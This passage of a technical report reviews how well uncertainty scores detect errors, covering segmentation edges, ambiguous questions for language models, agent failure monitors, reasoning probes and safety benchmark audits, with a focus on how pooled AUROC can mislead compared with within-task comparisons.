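Concentrating uncertainty at the edge can also be the wrong aim. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect whole anatomical structures that a model had segmented badly, with a Dice score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) below 0.7. It averaged the uncertainty over either the inside of each predicted structure or a band around its edge. On about 17,700 structures in CT scans, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 inside and 0.64 in the band for one of the two networks tested. Disagreement among five models reached 0.93 inside and 0.85 in the band. Edges tend to be uncertain in good and bad segmentations alike, so uncertainty inside a structure better indicates that the segmentation has failed.

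### What carries over to other tasks

The large number of pixels gives a false impression of precision. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so 200,000 pixels from 20 images contain far less information than 200,000 separate photographs. For an average such as an error rate, the usual approximation is

effective sample size = number of pixels ÷ (1 + (pixels per image − 1) × correlation within an image)

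With 10,000 pixels from each of 20 images and a correlation of 0.05 between pixels in the same image, the effective sample size is about 400. Maganti and Gowda account for this by resampling whole images when they calculate confidence intervals. The same care applies to other clustered data, such as many questions about one document or many readings from one patient.

The true and predicted contours also define different regions. Suppose a model draws the edge of a tumour 10 pixels too far out, so the errors form a ring 10 pixels wide. A 2-pixel band around the true edge contains the innermost 2 pixels of the ring, and a 2-pixel band around the predicted edge contains the outermost 2. The 6 pixels between them lie in neither band. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) uses the predicted contour to apply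 a separate warning threshold to each region, and counts the entire image as far from the boundary when the model finds no lesion. In *IMPACT-Seg*, a structure that the model misses completely gets no score, because there is no region to average over.

A pixel's distance from the place where the correct label changes also differs from its distance to a classifier's decision boundary. A pixel beside a sharp black-and-white edge may be very easy to label, while one in the middle of a faint tumour, far from the outline, may be near the model's decision boundary. The segmentation results show that a pooled AUROC can hide a weakness and reverse a ranking in real data. The size of the boundary drop on DRIVE or Kvasir therefore can't be used to estimate the drop for a photograph classifier or a language model.

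Finally, those other systems usually produce one output that a person can accept or check as a unit. Kahl and colleagues doubt that deferring individual pixels has a plausible use, since people normally review a whole image or case. Maganti and Gowda found that, on DRIVE, replacing single pixels with larger units such as patches changed which detector did best in 63% of the settings they tried.

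## Do uncertainty scores find errors when a question is ambiguous?

Uncertainty scores usually find errors less well when a question is ambiguous than when it has one clear answer, though part of the reported drop depends on how a study defines an error. A question with several defensible answers is the language-model counterpart of a photograph whose label people dispute. For example, Elsa and Anna are both correct answers to a question asking for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common each correct answer is by counting how often Wikipedia supports it. The counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives a label purity of 0.67.

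An image classifier chooses from a fixed set of classes, but a language model can write anything, so evaluators need another model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The possible answers also change from question to question, with no single boundary to measure distance from, so evaluators sort questions by an ambiguity label instead.

Low purity also doesn't necessarily mean more errors. A photograph halfway between a cat and a dog still has one official label, but a test can accept both "Elsa" and "Anna" as answers to an ambiguous question. If the test accepts both answers to a yes-or-no question, a model can't get it wrong.

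### What counts as an error

A question can be clear and still have many right answers, such as "Can you name an animal that lives in the desert?" Most studies count a response to these questions as correct if it matches any accepted answer. Other questions leave out something essential, such as "When was that building constructed?" A good response would ask which building is meant, so a study can count every definite answer as an error, even one that happens to be right and would be counted as correct under the first rule.

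The measured error rate also depends on how answers are matched to the reference answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) compared a language-model judge with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement. They used AmbigQA, a set of everyday questions, over half of which are ambiguous. The judge marked 53% of Qwen3-14B's answers correct, while AlignScore marked 33% of the same answers correct. For example, only the judge accepted "2001" when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year". A valid answer is also recorded as an error if it is missing from the reference list, which probably happens most often with ambiguous questions.

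### Detection on ambiguous and unambiguous questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on AmbigQA and two other datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and NATCONFQA is a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" They compared six uncertainty scores. One uses only the probability of the model's answer. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning. The other four mostly combine probabilities with agreement among answers.

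They also trained a small network to predict errors from all six scores together. Its within-stratum AUROCs, with AlignScore deciding what was correct, were:

| Base model | AmbigQA, unambiguous | AmbigQA, ambiguous | TriviaQA, unambiguous | TriviaQA, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.754 | 0.894 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.825 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.855 |
| A²Search-7B | 0.826 | 0.732 | 0.855 | 0.832 |

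The scores detect errors clearly less well on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, but still well above chance. The other two models, versions of Llama and Qwen trained to give more varied answers, had smaller gaps. With CoCoA, one of the six scores, AUROC was 0.757 on unambiguous questions and 0.708 on ambiguous ones for the Llama model, and 0.794 and 0.753 for the Qwen model.

Two details weaken the comparison. First, a language model, rather than people, labelled the ambiguous questions in TriviaQA. The study reports that about 16% of questions were ambiguous, but its accuracy figures imply that nearly half of the test questions were labelled that way, so the small gap on TriviaQA may reflect loose labelling. Second, the gap on AmbigQA depends on how an error is defined. The gap vanished for A²Search when the language-model judge decided which answers were correct. The prediction rejection ratio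 (PRR), which is 0 when answers are rejected at random and 1 when they are rejected perfectly, was 0.590 on unambiguous questions and 0.598 on ambiguous ones.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had already found a drop that varied with the type of question. For *MAQA*, they wrote 2,042 questions that ask for a complete list of answers, such as all the judges in the first season of a television show. On general-knowledge questions, the average AUROC of entropy was 0.75 with one answer and 0.68 with several. The AUROC of consistency among repeated responses fell less, from 0.81 to 0.79. One likely reason is that a request for the full list has a single right response, so a model that knows the list can repeat it each time, whereas a model that has to name one item can vary its choice without making an error.

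Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on AmbigQA than on their own questions. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of the largest token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.70 between their single-answer and multi-answer questions, but only from 0.79 to 0.77 between the corresponding parts of AmbigQA. They suggest that the model picks one reading of an ambiguous question and answers as if the question had only one answer. Their single-answer and multi-answer questions also covered different subjects, which could explain some of the larger drop.

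### Why ambiguity misleads the scores

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by writing three versions of each question. The first has a single answer, so an error shows that the model lacks the knowledge. The second asks for any one of several valid answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out a key detail, so the model cannot answer it without clarification. After people checked every question, 539 matched sets remained. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models.

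Several valid answers raise the uncertainty of correct responses. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, each has a probability of 1/N, and a score that takes the negative logarithm of that probability is

uncertainty score = −log(1/N) = log N

With four valid answers, the score is 1.39, the same as for a wrong answer that the model gives a probability of 0.25. Scores based on agreement have the same problem, because samples that name different valid answers look like guesses.

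For semantic entropy, the AUROCs within these two types of question were:

| Base model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Errors on each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 169 and 128 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 190 and 159 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 167 and 126 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 62 and 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 28 and 44 |

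Averaged over the five models, all 16 scores had a lower PRR when questions had several valid answers. For individual models, though, some scores did slightly better on these questions: 4 with Llama-3.1-8B and 7 with Qwen-2.5-14B, where the largest gain was 0.064. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have learned only one of the valid answers and give it every time, while a larger model has learned several and varies among them. They did not test this by checking which answers each model had learned. The large drop for Llama-3.3-70B is convincing, but GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors, so its AUROC of 0.731 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.055.

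GPT-4.1's stated confidence also detected errors less well on ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one answer and 0.625 on those with several. For the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the five scores that don't need token probabilities also did worse on ambiguous questions. For GPT-5.6, the PRR of the number of distinct meanings among sampled answers fell from 0.340 on questions with one answer to −0.029 on those with several, slightly worse than random.

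A missing detail has the opposite effect, because a model can settle on one reading and look certain. None of the five models asked for clarification on more than 3.5% of the underspecified questions, and three never did. The study counts every definite answer to these questions as an error, which leaves almost no correct outputs to compare with the errors. A within-stratum AUROC is therefore meaningless or undefined, so the researchers pooled these questions with the single-answer ones.

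The decomposition from earlier shows what their pooled AUROC contains. Llama-3.3-70B made 62 errors on the single-answer questions and, by definition, 539 on the underspecified ones, and all 477 of its correct outputs were on single-answer questions. The pooled AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.745, and the AUROC within the single-answer questions was 0.847. If A is the chance that an underspecified question outscores a correctly answered single-answer one, then

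62/601 × 0.847 + 539/601 × A = 0.745

which gives A = 0.73. So semantic entropy does respond to missing details, but less reliably than it responds to missing knowledge. A threshold low enough to flag most underspecified questions would also flag many correct answers.

### When uncertainty must track missing knowledge

Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why these scores work well on ordinary benchmarks. They treat each question as a choice among distinct meanings. Let p* be the true distribution of correct answers and p the model's distribution. Then

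cross-entropy of p* and p = entropy of p* + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy of p* is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p), is the part due to the model's lack of knowledge. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when the model gives too little probability to answers that are common in p*. If only one answer is right, the entropy of p* is zero and the divergence is −log of the probability the model gives to that answer.

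A model with high entropy on such a question cannot give any answer a large probability. If α is the largest probability that any answer can have at that level of entropy, the right answer has at most α too, so

KL(p* ‖ p) ≥ −log α

For example, a model that divides its probability equally between two answers has a divergence of at least 0.69, whichever answer is right.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, since a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose low entropy means that the model's favourite answer has a probability of at least γ. Each confident error then costs at least −log(1 − γ) in loss, so a model with a low average loss cannot make many of them. If L is the average loss and s is the share of questions with low entropy, then

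share of low-entropy answers that are right ≥ 1 − L ÷ (s × −log(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9, L = 0.2 and s = 0.8, at least 89% of the confident answers are right. This guarantee holds only for questions like those used to measure L, and it is weak when the model is rarely confident. A similar argument applies to ensembles, because the mutual information among their members cannot exceed the entropy of their average prediction.

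Both guarantees fail when several answers are valid. A model that divides its probability equally between Elsa and Anna has a divergence of zero if both are equally common answers, but 0.69 if only one is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any output distribution over K answers, one possible true distribution makes the divergence zero and another makes it at least log K. A score computed from the output distribution alone is the same in both cases. Disagreement in an ensemble doesn't reliably indicate error either, because two members that are certain of different answers disagree as much as possible, yet their average may exactly match the true distribution.

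To test this, they estimated p* from Wikipedia for questions from MAQA and AmbigQA and measured concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. Concordance extends AUROC to targets that are not simply right or wrong. Across three models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and seven scores, it was 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.49 to 0.65 on the MAQA questions and 0.56 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA questions. The scores included probes on the models' internal activations, which the theorems do not cover. On MAQA, the problem was worse for larger models. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA, while it rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA.

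The scores may still find wrong answers despite these near-random results, because a model can diverge from the Wikipedia distribution without being wrong. A model that always names Elsa is never wrong, but its divergence is about 0.89, more than the 0.69 of a model evenly split between a right answer and a wrong one. The target also assumes that an ideal model would give each answer as often as Wikipedia supports it, which Tomov and colleagues acknowledge nobody has shown. The difference in targets helps explain why Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who counted any accepted answer as correct, still found AUROCs above 0.7 on ambiguous questions.

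### Separate error predictors for the two kinds of question

If a score means different things on ambiguous and unambiguous questions, a system could interpret it separately for each. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one error predictor, E_a, for ambiguous questions and another, E_u, for unambiguous ones, and combined them as

error score = (1 − a) × E_u + a × E_a

With gold labels, meaning the dataset's own, a is 1 for an ambiguous question and 0 for any other. With predicted labels, a is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous, so the two predictors are blended. For Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy alone, the pooled AUROCs were:

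| Dataset | One predictor | Two predictors, gold labels | Two predictors, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| NATCONFQA | 0.598 | 0.959 | 0.745 |

The jump on NATCONFQA with gold labels comes entirely from pairs that cross the two strata. The accuracy figures imply that 82 of its 100 test questions were ambiguous, and the model got all 82 right because either yes or no was acceptable. It made 8 errors on the other 18 questions. Gold labels let the system rank those 18 above the rest, but the AUROC within them stayed at 0.625. The decomposition gives

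10/92 × 0.625 + 82/92 × 1 = 0.959

which is exactly the reported figure. Here ambiguity marks the easy region, and a near-perfect pooled AUROC hides weak detection on the only questions the model could get wrong.

Gold labels had a similar but much smaller effect on AmbigQA. They raised Qwen3-14B's pooled AUROC from 0.768 to 0.772 with SAR, a score that gives more weight to the words that matter most to an answer's meaning. The AUROC stayed at 0.817 on unambiguous questions and 0.702 on ambiguous ones, as expected, because rescaling a single score separately for each group doesn't change the order within either group.

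Predicted labels did improve detection within strata. On TriviaQA, they raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on unambiguous questions from 0.815 to 0.848, whereas gold labels left it at 0.816. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that a continuous estimate of ambiguity is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But on TriviaQA, the estimate distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.62. The improvement more likely occurs because the ambiguity model also uses the base model's internal activations, which contain information about errors that semantic entropy lacks.

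One of their own examples supports this. The question "How many levels does Pac-Man have?" has two possible answers: 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. A related method that adjusts the error score for predicted ambiguity cut this to 0.0%. But the estimated probability of ambiguity was only 0.53, and it was 0.44 for an unambiguous question about the number of lines in a sonnet, so ambiguity alone can hardly explain the drop.

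When the error predictor already had all six scores, adding predicted labels raised Qwen3-14B's pooled AUROC by only about 0.003 on AmbigQA and on TriviaQA. The researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for these results, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

A system that recognises a missing detail can also ask for it instead of estimating the chance of an error. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which omits details about the patient that could make the drug unsafe. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations to detect vague questions before the model answered. Requesting clarification when the probe flagged a question raised accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four models. However, a language model wrote the vague questions by editing clear ones, so the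 probe may partly detect signs of the editing. Clarification also would not help with a request for any desert animal, since that request is already clear.

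## What goes wrong when results from many tasks are pooled?

Pooling can give a detector a high AUROC for recognising which tasks are hard, even if its scores contain no information about which attempts at a task fail. It can also make a comparison between two detectors depend on the mix of tasks, so that one detector has the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC on the pooled results. Both problems come from pairs that span different strata. In the example of 10,000 inputs in two regions, these made up 78% of all pairs. With hundreds of tasks, they can make up more than 99.9%.

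### Agents that repeat the same task

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. A run can use a lot of computation before it fails, so developers build monitors that try to predict the failure early. Published monitors often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that developers usually compute these figures over runs of many different tasks. They measured how well monitors distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task by the same model. In this report's terms, the agent is the base model, a failed run is an error, and one model's runs of one task form a stratum.

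Their simplest example uses two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each repair ten times, and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor scores every run by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without looking at the run itself. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Failed run's score |
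|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 81 | higher |
| hard task | hard task | 9 | tied |
| easy task | easy task | 9 | tied |
| easy task | hard task | 1 | lower |

If ties count as one half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each task is 0.5 because all ten runs of a task have the same score.

In this example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare runs of the same task. That share shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With K tasks, equal numbers of runs and equal failure rates, it is 1/K, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. In a real collection of 500 tasks with ten runs each, it was about 0.07%, because on most tasks all ten runs had the same outcome and so formed no same-task pairs. By the guarantee given earlier, a pooled AUROC on that collection would have to exceed 0.9996 to prove that a monitor does better than chance within tasks.

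The largest collection contains 80,036 runs by three Llama models on software bugs. The researchers computed a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model's other runs of that task failed. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945, while a task's overall failure rate has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within the task. Predictors that read the first few turns of a run did much worse on the pooled measure and only slightly better within tasks:

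| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle uses the outcomes of other attempts at the same task, so its 0.945 can't be achieved on a new task. A predictor that used only the bug report and the name of the software project had a pooled AUROC of 0.598. On another collection, however, a predictor that used only the benchmark's difficulty rating and subject area scored 0.826, higher than the 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that used the runs.

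Monitors built by other researchers did no better early on. One called EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any steps, when only information about the task was available. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 at the end of the run. Probes on the agent's internal activations averaged 0.51, and the early monitors overall ranged from roughly 0.50 to 0.55.

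Within-task detection improved later in a run and was better for weaker agents. In a comparison of 17 models, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, since the models differ in more than ability, but it suggests that a monitor tested on a weak agent may not work on a stronger one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to see how much each kind of information helps when the number of tokens (words or parts of words) is fixed. With two million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when difficulty information was used to choose which tasks to attempt, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. On a second model, the researchers added a monitor that stopped suspicious runs after five turns. The number of solved tasks changed by between −4.2 and −0.6, which was not clearly different from zero.

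To find out how good such a monitor would have to be, they simulated monitors with chosen within-task AUROCs. Early stopping began to help at an AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of five million tokens and at about 0.84 with ten million. These thresholds come from one model's runs and are not general. On another collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, and it began to help only at 25 million. Some evidence also favours stopping runs. A system called FailFast–RestartSmart reportedly cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% by restarting runs that seemed likely to fail, but it raises no alarms during the first 20 steps.

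### Reasoning that has only just begun

A similar question arises when a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Several studies report that probes on the model's hidden states predict whether the answer will be right, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. In one study, the probe needed only the first four tokens, but the study used one attempt per problem, so every pair in its AUROC compared two different problems. This test cannot distinguish a probe that detects failing attempts from one that detects hard problems.

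In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) repeated the test on public data with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 mathematics problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the original study's 0.84. Bulut also applied the probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare. The average AUROC within these problems was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and the probe was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

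The pooled figure uses eight attempts per problem, while the within-problem figure uses all 256 attempts at the 22 problems. But those 22 problems account for 94% of the failures, so the within-problem test covers nearly all the errors. The pooled AUROC also fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut attributes this drop to information about the question fading from the hidden states as the model writes.

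Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using a larger collection of 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Each attempt's score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This score uses neither the question nor the attempt's reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported for probes. Marking the other attempts requires knowing the right answer, so the score can't be used as a detector in practice. It serves as a baseline, like the earlier detector that only recognised the region.

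Within a single problem, proxies of this kind give failed attempts lower error scores than successful ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in three of four attempts. For the failed attempt, the failure rate among the other three is 0, while for each successful attempt it is one third. The failed attempt therefore gets the lowest error score, and the within-problem AUROC is 0. This happens because the proxy leaves out the attempt's own result, so a probe's within-problem AUROC should be compared with 0.5, the value for a score that is the same for every attempt.

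Some attempts do show early signs of failure. Bulut trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which removes most of the information about difficulty. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. The signal was concentrated in three problems where failures were rare. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little or no reasoning.

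The evidence does not rule out a useful early signal in general. Bulut separately tested, on two small models, whether early signals improve on a baseline that uses only features of the question. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167. All the within-problem results come from mathematics, and larger models may behave differently.

### Matched pairs in safety benchmarks

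Some benchmarks contain matched cases, so evaluators can make a within-stratum comparison without repeated attempts. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks that test whether models that take both images and text can recognise danger. In one matched pair, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The photograph shows a rail yard from above in the safe case and a view from the track in the unsafe case. The score is the model's log-odds that the case is unsafe. The positives are unsafe cases rather than errors, but the same calculation applies. The paper compared the pooled AUROC with the share of matched pairs in which the unsafe case scores higher. That share is a within-stratum AUROC with each pair as a stratum.

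The audit found other high scores that did not require the ability under test. In the HoliSafe benchmark, the two cases in a pair share one image and differ only in the request. The best of 14 models had a pooled AUROC of 0.890, but one model reached 0.914 with the image removed. In the robot-simulator part of another benchmark, MSSBench, the best pooled AUROC was 0.715. On the 150 pairs with identical requests, where only the scene distinguished the two cases, no model exceeded 0.598.

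Matching inputs in pairs does not remove a shortcut that distinguishes the two members of a pair. In the chat part of MSSBench, the safe photographs come from a standard research collection and the unsafe ones from the web, and the unsafe ones tend to be larger. A rule that calls an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. A classifier that used only file properties such as size and format had an AUROC of 0.879, higher than any of the 14 models. The two best models evidently did not rely on size, since their AUROCs fell by only 0.013 and 0.006 when the researchers made all the images the same size. Without that check, a good within-pair result could have been due to differences between the files rather than between the scenes.

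### When the better detector depends on the mix

Even two detectors that both work within tasks can change places when the proportions of the tasks change. Let q_g be the share of inputs from task g, π_g the base model's error rate on that task, and p its overall error rate. Let d_gh be the difference between detectors A and B in the term A_gh of the earlier decomposition, which compares errors from g with correct outputs from h. Movahhedrad and colleagues write the difference in pooled AUROC as

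AUROC of A − AUROC of B = (sum over all g and h of q_g × q_h × π_g × (1 − π_h) × d_gh) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

Every term in the numerator contains a product of two shares, so the numerator is a quadratic form in the shares. The denominator is also a quadratic form, because p is a weighted sum of the shares and the shares add up to 1. The denominator is always positive, so the numerator alone determines which detector scores higher.

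Suppose there are two tasks, each with an error rate of one half. A leads B by 0.05 within each task, but its two cross-task terms are on average 0.10 lower than B's. The difference is then 0.05 × (q₁² + q₂²) − 0.20 × q₁ × q₂:

| Share of task 1 | Share of task 2 | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +0.050 |
| 90% | 10% | +0.023 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.002 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.013 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.025 |

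A wins on either task alone and loses on any mix in which the smaller task has more than about 21% of the inputs.

Checking every pair of tasks is not always enough either. The earlier detector is perfect within every group, but its scores depend mostly on the group's number. If half the outputs in each group are errors, its pooled AUROC is ½ + ½ × (sum of the groups' squared shares). That is 1 for a single group, at least 0.75 for any mix of two groups, and 0.667 for three groups of equal size. A second detector with an AUROC of 0.708 on every mix would score lower than the first in each group and on every mix of two, but higher on the equal mix of three. Movahhedrad and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any number of groups. They also prove that deciding whether one detector is better on every possible mix is coNP-hard, so an efficient method for large numbers of groups is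 unlikely to exist.

The researchers looked for reversals in real data using published scores from 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B. The answers cover exam questions, questions about a story, school mathematics and trivia. The researchers chose settings on one half of the data and compared all 595 pairs of methods on the other half. One method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs, and in 66 of these some mix of the tasks reversed the order.

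In one of the reversals, the probability of the whole answer beat a score based on contradictions among sampled answers by at least 0.014 on each of the four tasks and by 0.080 on an equal mix of them. On an even mix of only mathematics and trivia, the probability score was behind by 0.079. Reassigning about 17% of the inputs in the equal mix to other tasks would be enough to put it behind by 0.01.

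Many of the reversals depend on how the benchmark defines a correct answer. For the story questions, the official labels require an exact match with the reference, so a right answer with an extra "the" or a full stop is marked wrong. A more lenient rule changed 676 of the 2,000 labels. In the largest of the published examples, a method trailed by 0.123 with the official labels, but on the same mix it led by 0.216 with the lenient rule and by 0.307 with AlignScore. The half of the data used to choose settings had 62 reversals of a method that won on all four tasks. Only 13 of them, including the one between mathematics and trivia, held up on the other half under all three definitions of correctness.

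Comparisons were steadier on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. The researchers compared four error scores in pairs for a single image classifier at three levels of corruption severity, for a total of 18 comparisons. They first grouped the corruptions into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital). In 15 comparisons, one score won in every family, and all 15 winners stayed ahead on every mix of families when tested on other images. When the researchers treated each of the 15 types of corruption as its own group, one score won in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of these winners stayed ahead on every mix, one lost by at least 0.05 on some mix, and three cases remained unresolved.

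One likely reason for the difference is that all four image scores come from the same logits, so a corruption that shifts one score tends to shift the others too. The 35 language-model methods measure quite different things, from token probabilities to distances between hidden states, so their scales can change from task to task in unrelated ways.

### Ranking within strata

If a system uses its scores only within each task, the evaluator can leave out the cross-task pairs and average the within-task AUROCs. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, do this for a benchmark with four parts, and they decline to use the pooled figure as a summary. The average still depends on the weights. For detectors A and B in the example of 10,000 inputs, three reasonable choices give different answers:

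| Weight of each stratum | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Its share of the errors | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Its number of error-correct pairs | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight by pairs, which here gives the easy region more weight. They report that other weights made little difference to their early results. In Bulut's test, two weightings gave 0.496 and 0.515.

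Weighting by errors has a long history in medical statistics. Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, describe a version of the ROC curve for tests whose results depend on something else, such as a patient's age. An ordinary ROC curve applies one threshold to everyone. The covariate-adjusted curve uses a separate threshold in each stratum, chosen so that every stratum has the same false-positive rate f:

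adjusted true-positive rate at f = sum over g of e_g × (true-positive rate in g at f)

As before, e_g is the share of all errors that are in stratum g. The area under this curve equals the AUROC after the earlier correction, which ranks each score against those of the correct outputs in its stratum.

That method requires known correct outputs from every stratum. A simpler one ranks each score among all outputs of the same task, right or wrong, and so needs no labels. If each detector's scores then have the same distribution in every task, the difference between two detectors becomes

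AUROC of A − AUROC of B = (sum over g of q_g × π_g × (1 − π_g) × A's lead within g) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

Without the cross-task terms, a detector that leads within every task leads on every mix. When Movahhedrad and colleagues aligned the scores in this way, all 66 reversals disappeared. With ranks among correct outputs, one reversal remained. The order of the two detectors still depended on the mix in 347 of the 595 pairs, mostly because one detector was better on some tasks and the other was better on the rest, which rescaling within tasks cannot change.

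Both kinds of ranking discard information about which tasks have more errors, but in different ways. If each output is ranked among all outputs in its stratum, a single threshold flags the same share of every stratum. Suppose a detector is perfect within both regions of the earlier example, and a reviewer checks the top 10% of each. The reviewer sees 100 of the 400 boundary errors and all 90 easy ones, or 190 of 490 in total. With the detector that only recognised the region, the reviewer would have seen 400 errors by checking the same number of outputs.

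Using ranks among correct outputs equalises the false-positive rate instead. A perfect detector still ranks all 490 errors first. With an imperfect detector, a 5% false-positive rate produces about 446 false alarms in the easy region, which has at most 90 errors, and 30 in the boundary region, which has 400. A reviewer with limited time would usually want a lower threshold near the boundary and a higher one elsewhere.

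### A gain and a loss in object detection

In their study of unfamiliar objects in photographs, Lee and colleagues tested ranking within strata on real images as well as on the constructed example described earlier. They divided the boxes into eight strata by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. On PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.742 with one scale for all boxes. Ranking each box among familiar objects of similar size raised it to 0.918. The order within each size did not change, so the whole gain came from pairs of boxes of different sizes, which were about 84% of all pairs.

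False alarm rates also became more even across strata. Before ranking by size, a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar objects flagged between 0.05% and 20.1% of them. After ranking, it flagged between 2.5% and 6.3%.

Using a single scale for all boxes also made the wrong layer of the network look like the best place to measure the distance. On that scale, the AUROC was 0.780 for the final class scores and 0.742 for the last layer of the general image-processing part. After ranking within strata and a small further correction for size, the order reversed, with AUROCs of 0.769 and 0.930.

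With a different detector on driving scenes, the full correction lowered the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. Only 2.7% of the familiar objects touched the edge of the image, but about a third of the unfamiliar ones did. Touching the edge therefore helped identify unfamiliar objects, with an AUROC of about 0.65 by itself, and ranking within strata removed this cue. The cue may be a product of how the benchmark was built, because its familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different collections of photographs, which may frame their subjects differently. If so, a camera in a car could not rely on it, and the lower AUROC would be the better guide.

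Barrios and Barrios tried a related correction that needs no reference set. The benchmark VSCBench pairs each of 250 requests with three safe and three unsafe images. They subtracted the average score of a request's six images from each of the six scores, which raised the pooled AUROC, averaged over 14 models, from 0.749 to 0.834. Part of that gain could come from every group being half unsafe, so they repeated the procedure with artificial groups that mixed images from different requests. The AUROC then reached only 0.765, so most of the gain depends on comparing images that share a request.

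This correction works only if each group contains both kinds of case. In a group of six safe images, some would still score above the group's average and look suspicious. Groups of agent runs would often fail this condition, since all ten runs succeeded or all ten failed on 59% of the tasks in the 500-task collection. Subtracting each task's average score would remove the difference between tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves.

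## How do results per region bear on decisions to accept or defer?

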